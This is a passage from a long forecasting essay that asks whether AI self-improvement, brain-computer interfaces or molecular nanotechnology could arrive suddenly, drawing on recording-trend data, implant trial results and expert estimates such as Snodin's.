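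Bottlenecks can turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use to a tenth would lower the total from 100 units to 55. Cutting its use to zero would lower the total to 50, and no further gains would be possible. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year would halve the total in about eight months anyway, so this spurt would be too small to count as a discontinuity. It could still mislead a forecaster who measured progress during the spurt and assumed the new rate would last.

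The evidence from Anthropic fits this picture. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the company reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's November report found much faster progress, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up the work 1.7-fold. That is less than a doubling, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict, though they suggest that AI's contribution is growing. The speedup doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because AI could make research 1.7 times as fast and then stop getting more useful to researchers.

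*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. Progress can still be rapid for other reasons when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

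The time between generations determines how quickly such a change would become noticeable. Neutrons pass through thousands of generations in moments, but companies take months to develop a new AI model. If a new generation came every four months and each improvement were 10% larger than the last, improvements would be only 2.6 times as large after ten generations, or more than three years. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy therefore exaggerates how sudden the change would be if the number rose just above 1. A much faster takeoff would require the number to rise well above 1, or AI to shorten the development cycle.

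Outsiders can't yet track this closely. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, a forecaster could check whether the gain per index point was approaching 15% without waiting for the acceleration to appear in benchmark scores.

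## Could brain-computer interfaces arrive early enough to matter?

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly to keep up with AI. A brain-computer interface (BCI) could bypass speaking and typing. If an AI that beats the best human research team arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, healthy people would need useful implants almost immediately for BCIs to affect the AI forecasts. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI is closer to the truth, implant developers have more than twenty years.

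### How an implant reads from the brain and writes to it

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a nearby electrode picks up the small voltage changes these cause. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) explains that each electrode picks up several neurons, and each neuron usually shows up on several neighboring electrodes. Software can separate the neurons by comparing spikes across electrodes, but many human implants skip this step and just count the spikes on each electrode.

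A program called a decoder then turns the counts into a command. For a computer cursor, a simple decoder is

*v* = *Wr* + *b*

where *r* lists the recent spike counts on all the electrodes and *v* is the velocity of the cursor. The software estimates the constants *W* and *b* while the user tries to follow a moving target. Neuralink's users begin by trying to move a paralyzed hand, and after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand, according to the company's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Speech implants work in a similar way, but they record from the areas that control the face and mouth, and a language model helps to pick the most likely words.

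Some devices also send signals into the brain, using small currents from electrodes to make nearby neurons fire. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*, a 2018 review, describes grids of electrodes over the visual cortex that let blind people learn to recognize simple objects. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial touch signals improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

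Restoring speech or movement is easier than augmenting a healthy person, because the user's brain already produces the right signals and only the route to the muscles is damaged. An augmenting device has to outperform a working hand or voice, or add an ability that a healthy brain lacks. Adding an ability would probably require writing information into the brain in a usable form, and doing so better than a screen does through the eyes. The device would also have to be safe enough to justify surgery on a healthy person.

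### The trend in recorded neurons

Forecasters have a long record of progress on half of the problem, reading signals from the brain. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) used 56 studies going back to the 1950s to estimate that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. By simple extrapolation, they calculated that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons within about 15 years. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a 2013 paper, put the capacity of electrode arrays at about 250 neurons. Going from 250 to 1,000 takes two doublings, or about 15 years at the estimated rate.

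Musacchio judges that the prediction has largely held. Laboratories now routinely record from hundreds to thousands of neurons, mostly in animals.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, partly because of the way people fit the curve. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a blog post by a neuroscience researcher, reports that Stevenson had updated his figure to 6 years. The post's own model, which gives more weight to the largest recordings, produced 4.5 years. A second model, in which progress itself accelerates, gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years. (His website, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about 7.)

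The interval of 3.5 to 3.7 years is too narrow to take literally. The model treats the number of recorded neurons as a Poisson count, so if the predicted average is 1,000 neurons, nearly all results should fall between about 940 and 1,060. In practice, the number depends heavily on which probe the laboratory used. The accelerating curve may still be right, but the data can't determine its current slope that precisely.

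Optical methods, which use light to record neurons that carry a fluorescent marker, have improved even faster, with a doubling time of slightly under two years in the same post. By 2013, researchers had followed about 100,000 neurons in zebrafish larvae, but they captured each one only about once every 1.25 seconds, and a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Zebrafish larvae are also transparent, whereas human brain tissue scatters light, and human neurons would first need the marker. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, note that optical methods lose some speed, signal quality or depth in order to record more neurons. A forecaster would need a reason to think these problems are close to a solution before applying the two-year doubling time to human implants.

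### From a thousand channels to a million

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each one records about one neuron on average, recording a million neurons would take about a thousand times as many electrodes, or ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for ten doublings | Date, starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording's original estimate | 74 years | 2100 |
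| 6 years | Stevenson's later update | 60 years | 2086 |
| 4.5 years | xcorr's constant-rate model | 45 years | 2071 |
| 3.6 years | Current rate in xcorr's accelerating model | 36 years | 2062 |
| 2 years | Optical recording | 20 years | 2046 |

xcorr projected a million neurons by 2045 for electrodes, much earlier than the 2062 in the table. The projection assumes that the doubling time keeps getting shorter, and it starts from the best laboratory recordings rather than a device that a person can live with for years. Human implants have lagged behind. The first volunteer in BrainGate, a long-running academic project, received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received about 1,000 in 2024. That is a doubling every six years, although two devices hardly make a trend.

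A jump could bring the date forward. With a doubling time of 7.4 years, an implant with only 2.6 times as many channels as expected would be ten years ahead of trend, enough to count as a discontinuity. Going straight from a thousand channels to a million would be a jump of 74 years. Such a device is conceivable, since chip makers can already fit huge numbers of components in a small space. But the channels also need to survive in living tissue without damaging it, and their data has to get out of the skull without heating the brain.

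A million channels would also be less useful than one might expect. Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If decoding followed the same pattern, going from a thousand neurons to a million would help about as much as going from one to a thousand. They expected accuracy to level off once researchers had recorded most of the relevant neurons. Urai and colleagues add that a small number of underlying patterns often explains most of the activity related to an animal's behavior, so a decoder may not need most of the extra neurons.

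### Speech and typing

How fast people can communicate through an implant is closer to what users care about. In 2017 the fastest BrainGate volunteer typed about eight words a minute by moving a cursor over a keyboard. By 2021 another volunteer could produce 18 words (90 characters) a minute by imagining handwriting.

Then speech decoding overtook both methods. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, reports two studies published together in 2023. The first reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the second reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. The review compares these with 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation. The second system got 23.8% of words wrong, according to a list of results by Live in the Future, so its user would have had about 15 errors to fix every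 minute.

The system that reached 78 words per minute arrived about five years ahead of an exponential trend drawn through the earlier results of 8 and 18, though two results make a very short trend. That lead is roughly the size of the largest jump in computer chess and well below the threshold for a discontinuity. The advance had little to do with the number of electrodes, so someone tracking only that number would have missed it. BrainGate's speech volunteer had about 250 electrodes, compared with about 200 for its handwriting volunteer, but produced more than three times as many words per minute.

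Typing has also improved. Live in the Future lists a 2026 BrainGate result of 22 words a minute for imagined typing, and Neuralink reports up to 40 for participants who imagined moving their fingers. None of these systems is faster than a healthy person. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, and nearly everyone can speak faster than the best speech implant.

Extending the trend past 160 words a minute would be a mistake. These implants read the brain's attempts to move the mouth or hand, and the results give no evidence that people can attempt to speak much faster than they speak. Speech implants will probably approach natural speed, which would greatly help people who have lost their voices. Exceeding that speed would require decoding something other than attempted movement.

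### Would a faster connection speed up thought?

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that they don't. They measure behavior in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A good typist produces two words a second, with about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

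2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

A typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second. Most of the other activities they list fall between 5 and 50 bits per second, while the senses collect about a billion.

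If that is right, a high-speed connection to the brain would have little information to carry. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. The paper estimates that speech at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second, but its table also lists a study of 17 languages that found 39. The difference comes mainly from how predictable each study assumes speech to be. Even at 50 bits per second, the rate would be millions of times lower than that of the senses.

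Neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thought. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nonetheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight," according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Their objection suggests that an implant could help someone control a robotic body gracefully, but it gives little reason to expect that one would help someone write a research paper faster.

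Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants with many channels, so he has a commercial reason to disagree with Zheng and Meister. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he largely accepts their figures but argues that a device may need detailed recordings to recover a simple message, just as a traffic camera needs many pixels to read the few characters on a license plate. He also points out that describing a person's posture takes far more than 10 bits per second. With 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second, it takes about 465 bits per second.

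Both points are sound and support building better implants for paralyzed people, but they give no reason to expect faster thought. Angle himself writes that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

Paradromics reports that its device has transmitted more than 200 bits per second in sheep, but this doesn't contradict the 10-bit limit. In a demonstration, researchers played tones to a sheep, with five tones standing for each letter, and decoded the letters from its brain activity. The sheep didn't have to choose or understand anything. The test shows how much information the device can read from the brain, but not how fast an animal or person can form a message.

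Jiang makes this distinction more generally. An implant may pick up words that the user is reading, imagining or deciding not to say, and none of these should be sent as messages. The more the device can read, the more the user has to confirm or reject. For healthy people, muscles already solve this problem. Strasser notes in *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision* that idle thoughts don't press keys. Developers can work around the problem, for example by training software to recognize when a person is trying to speak, but this has to be very reliable before healthy people would prefer an implant to a keyboard.

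Jiang leaves open the possibility that people have a faster inner stream of ideas than any current test can detect. All the measurements come from people using their bodies and senses, so none of them can rule this out. But the speedcubing and card results make it less likely, because fingers and tongues didn't limit speed in those tasks.

Information rate also doesn't measure intelligence. A chess grandmaster and a beginner who each pick one of 30 legal moves every minute both produce about five bits a minute, but the grandmaster's moves are much better. So the bandwidth argument doesn't rule out an implant that improves memory, concentration or judgment. But such an implant would have to change how the brain works, probably through stimulation, and a trend in the number of recorded neurons doesn't show when that will be possible. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning but doubts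 that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the hands, senses and habits of the person who learned it.

### Trials at the end of 2026

Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. Its trials are open in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. According to the company, several participants have matched the 8–10 bits per second that it gives for healthy people using a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. (The benchmark depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, measured about 5–6 bits per second for a mouse, and less than half a bit for a BCI that needs no surgery.)

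On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a trial called LINK for people with the paralyzing disease ALS. The company calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). A pivotal trial is meant to produce the main evidence for an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental. The trial will measure whether participants can control devices well enough to become more independent, and whether the implant is safe and reliable over the long term (Engadget, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

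AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary, gives the follow-up period as 24 months. If Neuralink implanted the last participant at the end of 2027, follow-up would end in late 2029, and the FDA would then need time to review the results. The company might be able to apply with earlier data. The approval would cover people with severe paralysis, and a company that wanted to sell implants to healthy people would have to show a benefit worth the risk of brain surgery.

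The surgery is getting easier. In June 2026 Neuralink inserted electrodes through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without first opening it as surgeons otherwise have to. The electrode threads in its first patient had partly pulled out of the brain, but after changes to the procedure the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company, which is the source of all these results, also reports no serious side effects caused by the device.

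Durability and ease of use are improving too. In June, researchers reported on the long-term use of a speech implant at home. In October, Neuralink's engineers spent three days at the home of a man in its speech trial and built a prototype that let him make phone calls in a voice generated from his brain activity, Tesla Mag reported. Neuralink has also collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company moved a decoder from one participant to another and kept 99% of its settings fixed. The transferred decoder still outperformed the second participant's existing one. If this works widely, new users will need less training, and each additional user will make the system slightly better for the others. That could speed up progress considerably once implants are common.

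Neuralink's competitors make different compromises. Synchron places its electrodes in a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. Paradromics claims that its device is 100–200 times as fast as Synchron's, though it is comparing results from sheep with results from people. In China, StairMed and NeuroXess have also tested implants in patients. With this many groups working on the problem, a setback at one company is less likely to stop progress.

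None of this work tests enhancement. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with paralysis, speech loss and, soon, blindness. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, finds the case for combining AI with implants strongest in supervised medical use rather than "speculative enhancement."

### Dated predictions

| Prediction | Due by | Result so far |
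|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011: recordings of about 1,000 neurons | About 2026 | Largely correct |
| Facebook, 2017: typing 100 words a minute directly from the brain, without surgery | Within a few years | Facebook dropped the headset project in 2021 |
| Musk, 2019: first Neuralink implant in a person | End of 2020 | Happened in January 2024 |
| Musk, 2025: high-volume production of implants | 2026 | No public sign of it by late November |
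| xcorr, 2021: recordings of a million neurons | 2045 | Open |

In July 2019, Musk predicted the first implant within about 17 months. It took 54, roughly three times as long. His forecast was still much better than those of many futurists, because the event did happen and his company had money and a concrete plan. But the delay matters a lot when comparing implants with AI. If a similar five-year plan to offer implants to healthy people took three times as long, they would arrive in 2041 instead of 2031.

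The forecast of high-volume production is harder to score, because a factory can start up before many patients receive its product, but the number of participants gives some indication. Neuralink went from three at the end of 2024 to 21 in late January 2026, or about 1.4 new participants a month. By late November 2026 it reported "30+." If that means fewer than 40, the company had added between 0.9 and 1.8 a month since January. Unless it has been stockpiling devices, it isn't producing them in high volume by any normal standard.

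Stevenson and Kording's forecast did best and was also the most modest. It extended a measured trend by two doublings and didn't predict how anyone would use the extra neurons.

### Keeping pace with AI

The argument for implants as a response to AI is that AI systems can read and write far faster than people, so people who supervise them may become a bottleneck. An implant that let people give instructions and absorb results more quickly might keep them involved in decisions they would otherwise have to hand over. Neuralink's October prototype included an AI agent that the participant could activate by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the company presented it as an early example of what a faster link could allow.

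This is a major improvement for a man who can't speak, but a healthy person can already say the same words aloud to an AI agent. An implant is most useful for giving detailed commands, and agents need fewer of those as they get better, so the connection to the user becomes less of a bottleneck.

Even a perfect typing implant would have a limited effect on research. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of an eight-hour day typing. Doubling the typing speed would save one hour, enough to do about 14% more work. If typing took no time, the gain would be 33%. These estimates are generous, because people often type slowly while thinking about what to write, and dictation software offers some of the same gain without surgery. By comparison, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast.

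An AI can produce more text in a minute than its supervisor can read in a day. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28–45 bits per second, already among the fastest activities on their list. An implant that delivered words ten times as fast would help only if the supervisor's brain could also understand them ten times as fast.

The number of users matters too. If the number of people with implants doubled every year from 30 at the end of 2026, it would reach 10,000 in a little over eight years and a million in fifteen. Ten thousand people could be enough to affect AI research if they were the right people and the implants made them better at it. So far, no implant has been shown to benefit healthy people enough to persuade them to get one.

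Forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in the late 2020s can reasonably ignore BCIs. A sudden improvement in channel counts wouldn't change this, because the trials would still take years and the bandwidth argument would still apply. For forecasts centered on 2050, implants that help healthy people are a real possibility, though the evidence so far gives no good way to predict when they will arrive.

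A controlled test showing that an implant helps healthy volunteers learn faster, remember more or solve harder problems would be a much better warning sign than a record number of channels. Both groups should have access to the best AI software available, because an implant would have to improve on it. If independent researchers repeated the result, forecasters should take enhancement much more seriously, even if the implant had only a few hundred electrodes.

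## Could molecular nanotechnology arrive suddenly?

Molecular nanotechnology could in theory spread much faster than brain implants, because its machines would build more machines of the same kind. If that is right, one laboratory success could turn into a large industry within months. Outsiders can follow progress on brain implants, by contrast, because companies test them on a few dozen people at a time.

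### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular nanotechnology in *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981). He argued that scientists who learned to design proteins could use them to build machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he contrasted this with "bulk technology," which handles atoms in huge numbers and, in his view, includes everything from flint tools to silicon chips. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* works through the physics.

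In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until they collide, often at the wrong place or angle. Drexler's machine would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object it was building. Engineers call this mechanosynthesis. According to the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the machine's physical force would supply any energy the reaction needed.

Molecular machines could be very fast because they would be small. If an arm shrinks by a factor of a million and its tip moves at the same speed, each stroke is a million times shorter, so the arm can make a million times as many strokes per second. Drexler argues that a given weight of machinery would therefore produce a million times as much per hour.

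Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance that *Nanosystems* projects. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom. A full system could build a one-kilogram object, or double its own equipment, in less than three hours.

### From one machine to a kilogram

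A single machine that places atoms one by one would be almost useless unless it could copy itself. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble it.

Lewis (2009), who worked with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler cofounded, describes a design by the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix. It starts with a fabricator 200 nanometers across that builds blocks of its own size. A typical block has 8,000 parts with about 176,000 atoms each, or 1.4 billion atoms, so it would take 23 minutes to build at a million atoms a second. If each block were another fabricator, their number would double every 23 minutes. After 55 doublings, or about 21 hours, the fabricators would have a total mass of a kilogram.

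This calculation assumes unlimited power and raw materials and no mistakes, and it takes its speed from Drexler's theory. But even if each doubling took three days, the same growth would take less than six months. Output would be negligible for decades while people tried to build the first fabricator, and then it would rise enormously. This is the main reason to expect a sudden arrival. Lewis acknowledges that Phoenix's design does not cover how to build the first fabricator.

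The machines would need to make a wide range of useful products as well as copy themselves rapidly. Some bacteria already double about every 20 minutes, but nobody can get them to build a computer.

### Arguing from physical law

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. He specifies a machine that nobody can build yet and uses accepted physics to calculate whether it would hold together and how well it would work. For example, he used transition-state theory, a standard way of estimating reaction rates, to argue that precise positioning would allow millions of reliable reactions a second. If he leaves generous margins, the real machine can perform worse than he assumed and still be useful.

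The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the US nanotechnology program, compares work on molecular nanotechnology to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite came 54 years later. The chapter also places studies of space elevators, which nobody has built, in this tradition. Drexler has compared his own work both to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and to the calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project, where the wait was only a few years.

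Drexler's argument that molecular nanotechnology is feasible, even if correct, is little help in predicting when it might arrive. His calculations describe how a machine would behave once it existed, and as the National Research Council points out, showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it.

### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about whether molecular assemblers are physically possible.

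Drexler and Smalley first debated whether an assembler would need fingers to control each atom. Smalley had written in 2001 that it would, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his machines, like enzymes, neither have nor need such fingers. The machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors. Drexler was right about this, and Smalley accepted that a tool resembling an enzyme could do precise chemistry.

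Smalley then asked what such a tool could make, since enzymes work only in water and so can't produce steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods.

Smalley exaggerated the need for water. The National Research Council mentions that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis works in a nonaqueous environment. But this one natural exception falls far short of establishing a general chemistry for building computers.

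Smalley's best objection was that a robot arm can't adequately control a chemical reaction. Many atoms shift at once during a reaction, while the arm controls only a few directions of movement, so pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Drexler had already argued that engineers could choose different conditions or a different product, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. In the final letter, Smalley answered that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

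A short list of reactions might be enough, since in Phoenix's design a few can fill almost any shape with diamond. The dispute is then about whether those reactions would work billions of times in a row, which only experiments can show. In 2000 the physicist Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. This showed that at least one reaction can be done this way, but it was done slowly, and it doesn't show whether the reactions in Phoenix's design would be reliable enough.

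Smalley ended by treating Drexler's lack of a working strategy as an admission that the idea couldn't work. The lack of a strategy doesn't show that, but it is a good reason to expect a long wait. The history fits well with a remark of Smalley's, which Drexler had quoted earlier, that scientists who call something possible are "probably underestimating how long it will take," and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

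### What the reviews concluded

Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together without outside guidance, was feasible for manufacturing. The council's committee found it feasible for materials and simple devices. It left open whether Drexler's more ambitious factories were feasible, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. It wrote that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that tested the theory.

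Nine years later, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus. It noted that the National Research Council had identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting that it found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, but it had discussed the subject only briefly.

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work for only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, saw no clear way to get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard, dry ones described in *Nanosystems*.

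The interviewees agreed that someone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by the arrival of molecular nanotechnology, unless a government developed it in secret. This is useful evidence against a jump without warning, but it comes from a brief investigation with five main interviewees, including Drexler and Phoenix. The investigator had previously worked with Drexler.

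### Forecasts and their results

Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap Drexler helped lead, is the most detailed plan for reaching this goal. It sorts future capabilities into three "horizons," from DNA frameworks and biosensors to exaflop laptops and manufacturing with molecular machines. The horizons have no dates, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The roadmap does say that continuing Moore's law would require atomic precision, probably within 15 years.

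In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, reports a much more cautious guess by Robin Hanson.

| Forecast | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2003: molecular assembly provides tools against poverty and disease | 2020s | Not so far, with three years left |
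| National Research Council, 2006: industrial lithography reaches atomic dimensions if feature sizes keep halving every five years | About 2046 | Open |
| Battelle and Foresight, 2007: Moore's law requires atomic precision | By about 2022 | Companies still made chips without atomic precision |
| Hanson, 2013: something like advanced nanotechnology | In 100–300 years | Open |
| Drexler and Phoenix, about 2015: possible within a decade with enough money and agreement on a route | About 2025 | Did not happen, but neither did the large coordinated effort |

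Few of the forecasts in the table clearly failed, partly because several were conditional. Drexler and Phoenix can reasonably say that nobody tried their plan. But forecasting an actual date also requires estimating how likely anyone is to try. If there was a 10% chance of a major program and a 50% chance that it would succeed within ten years, the forecast for success in that time should have been 5%.

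### Snodin's estimate

Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD, wrote his estimate after about nine months of full-time work on the subject. By "advanced nanotechnology" he means nanoscale machinery that can make a wide range of high-performance products for about $1,000 a kilogram or less, and produce its own weight in products every three days.

He gives a 20–70% chance that this is possible at all. If it is, his median arrival date is around 2110. He estimates a 4–5% chance that it arrives by 2040, and calls all these numbers very unstable.

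His main reason for expecting a long wait is slow progress. He guesses that researchers had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At that rate the rest would take another 315 years, so even his median of 2110 requires progress to average more than three times that rate. The early steps also have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for them.

But few people have worked directly on the problem, so the slow progress so far may be a poor guide to what a serious effort could achieve. Snodin guesses that well-directed funding comes to $10–100 million a year. Jones had told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would substantially expand the field, so the field may already be getting that much. But Snodin thinks most of the money goes to work with scanning probes, which he considers the less promising route.

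The estimate for 2040 has two parts. Snodin gives a 1–2% chance that nanotechnology arrives before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For nanotechnology that comes after such AI, he multiplies three guesses:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%

The three probabilities are the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and the chance that AI then leads to it by 2040. The 16% for transformative AI now looks low. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which would raise the overall result to 7%. Someone who put the chance of transformative AI at 90% would get 18%, and probably more, because an earlier AI would have more years to work on the problem. Much of the disagreement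 about when nanotechnology will arrive therefore comes from different forecasts about AI.

### What laboratories can do

Researchers have been able to move single atoms since 1989, when IBM did it with the extremely sharp tip of a scanning probe microscope. Most early experiments moved metal atoms on metal surfaces, and the resulting structures fell apart unless they stayed extremely cold.

Another method produces stronger structures. Researchers cover a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with current from the tip, and let other chemicals react with the exposed spots. The National Research Council reports that by 2004 an Australian team had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal.

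Precision can't improve much beyond one atom, so speed and the range of possible reactions are better measures of progress. A tip that placed one atom a second would take 45 years to build a single block of Phoenix's design. Snodin judged in 2022 that atomic manipulation had not improved very much since the IBM demonstration.

Scientists can build much larger structures from DNA. They design strands that fold and stick together in solution, and by 2007 they could make three-dimensional frameworks of around a million atoms. According to Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute, such a framework could have 1,000 binding sites, each of which could hold a different component. But Phoenix's block has about 1,400 times as many atoms, and DNA is floppy. Drexler has a concept for a 3D printer made of biological molecules, but he expects it to be accurate only to about one nanometer, ten times coarser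 than the machines in *Nanosystems*.

Protein design has changed the most, because AI systems such as AlphaFold can predict the shape a protein will fold into. Drexler proposed this path in 1981. However, as of 2022 nobody had shown that a protein structure could position molecules and assemble something from them, which Snodin considers perhaps the first step on this route. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still described the technology as at an early stage. Both assessments came before the AI models of 2025 and 2026, which may have sped up the work.

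### A threshold for copying

The error rate could act as a threshold for machines that copy themselves, much as range did for planes crossing the Atlantic. The National Research Council warns that the chance of a serious mistake rises with the number of parts. Suppose one misplaced atom ruins a fabricator of 1.4 billion atoms. If the chance of an error at each step is *p*, the chance of a perfect copy is about

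exp(−1.4 × 10⁹ × *p*)

At 23 minutes per attempt, a small improvement makes a huge difference:

| Errors | Chance that a copy is perfect | Average time per perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million atoms | Less than 1 in a million | 58 years |
| 1 in a billion atoms | 24% | 1.6 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion atoms | 87% | 27 minutes |

A laboratory could therefore reduce its errors steadily for decades with almost no growth in output, then get rapid growth from one more tenfold improvement. Drexler would reply that a good design includes spare parts, so that one mistake doesn't ruin the machine. That would make the required error rate easier to reach, but copying accuracy would still need to pass some threshold before output grew rapidly.

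None of the three techniques appears to be one step away from molecular nanotechnology. Scanning probes are slow, large machines that can't copy their own parts. DNA isn't stiff enough, and protein machines had not yet done the basic positioning.

Drexler's own plan also has several stages. Engineers would use self-assembled machines in solution to gain limited control, then use that control to build better machines. Each stage would give observers some warning. Snodin expects years of visible work by companies and universities, and thinks observers would notice even a secret project because the relevant academics would suddenly stop publishing. He thinks the most likely surprise is fast progress with scanning probes.

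### More computing power and access to the brain

Nanotechnology could speed up AI by making computers much cheaper. *Nanosystems* projects 10^16 instructions a second per watt. If such machines gave AI developers 10,000 times as much computing power for the same money, the gain would equal about 8.4 years of algorithmic progress. This assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The gain would fall slightly short of a ten-year discontinuity, but it would still make most current AI forecasts wrong.

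By Snodin's estimates, nanotechnology has only a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers around 2027 can therefore ignore nanotechnology's possible effect on AI timelines, and even those whose forecasts center on 2050 should give it little weight.

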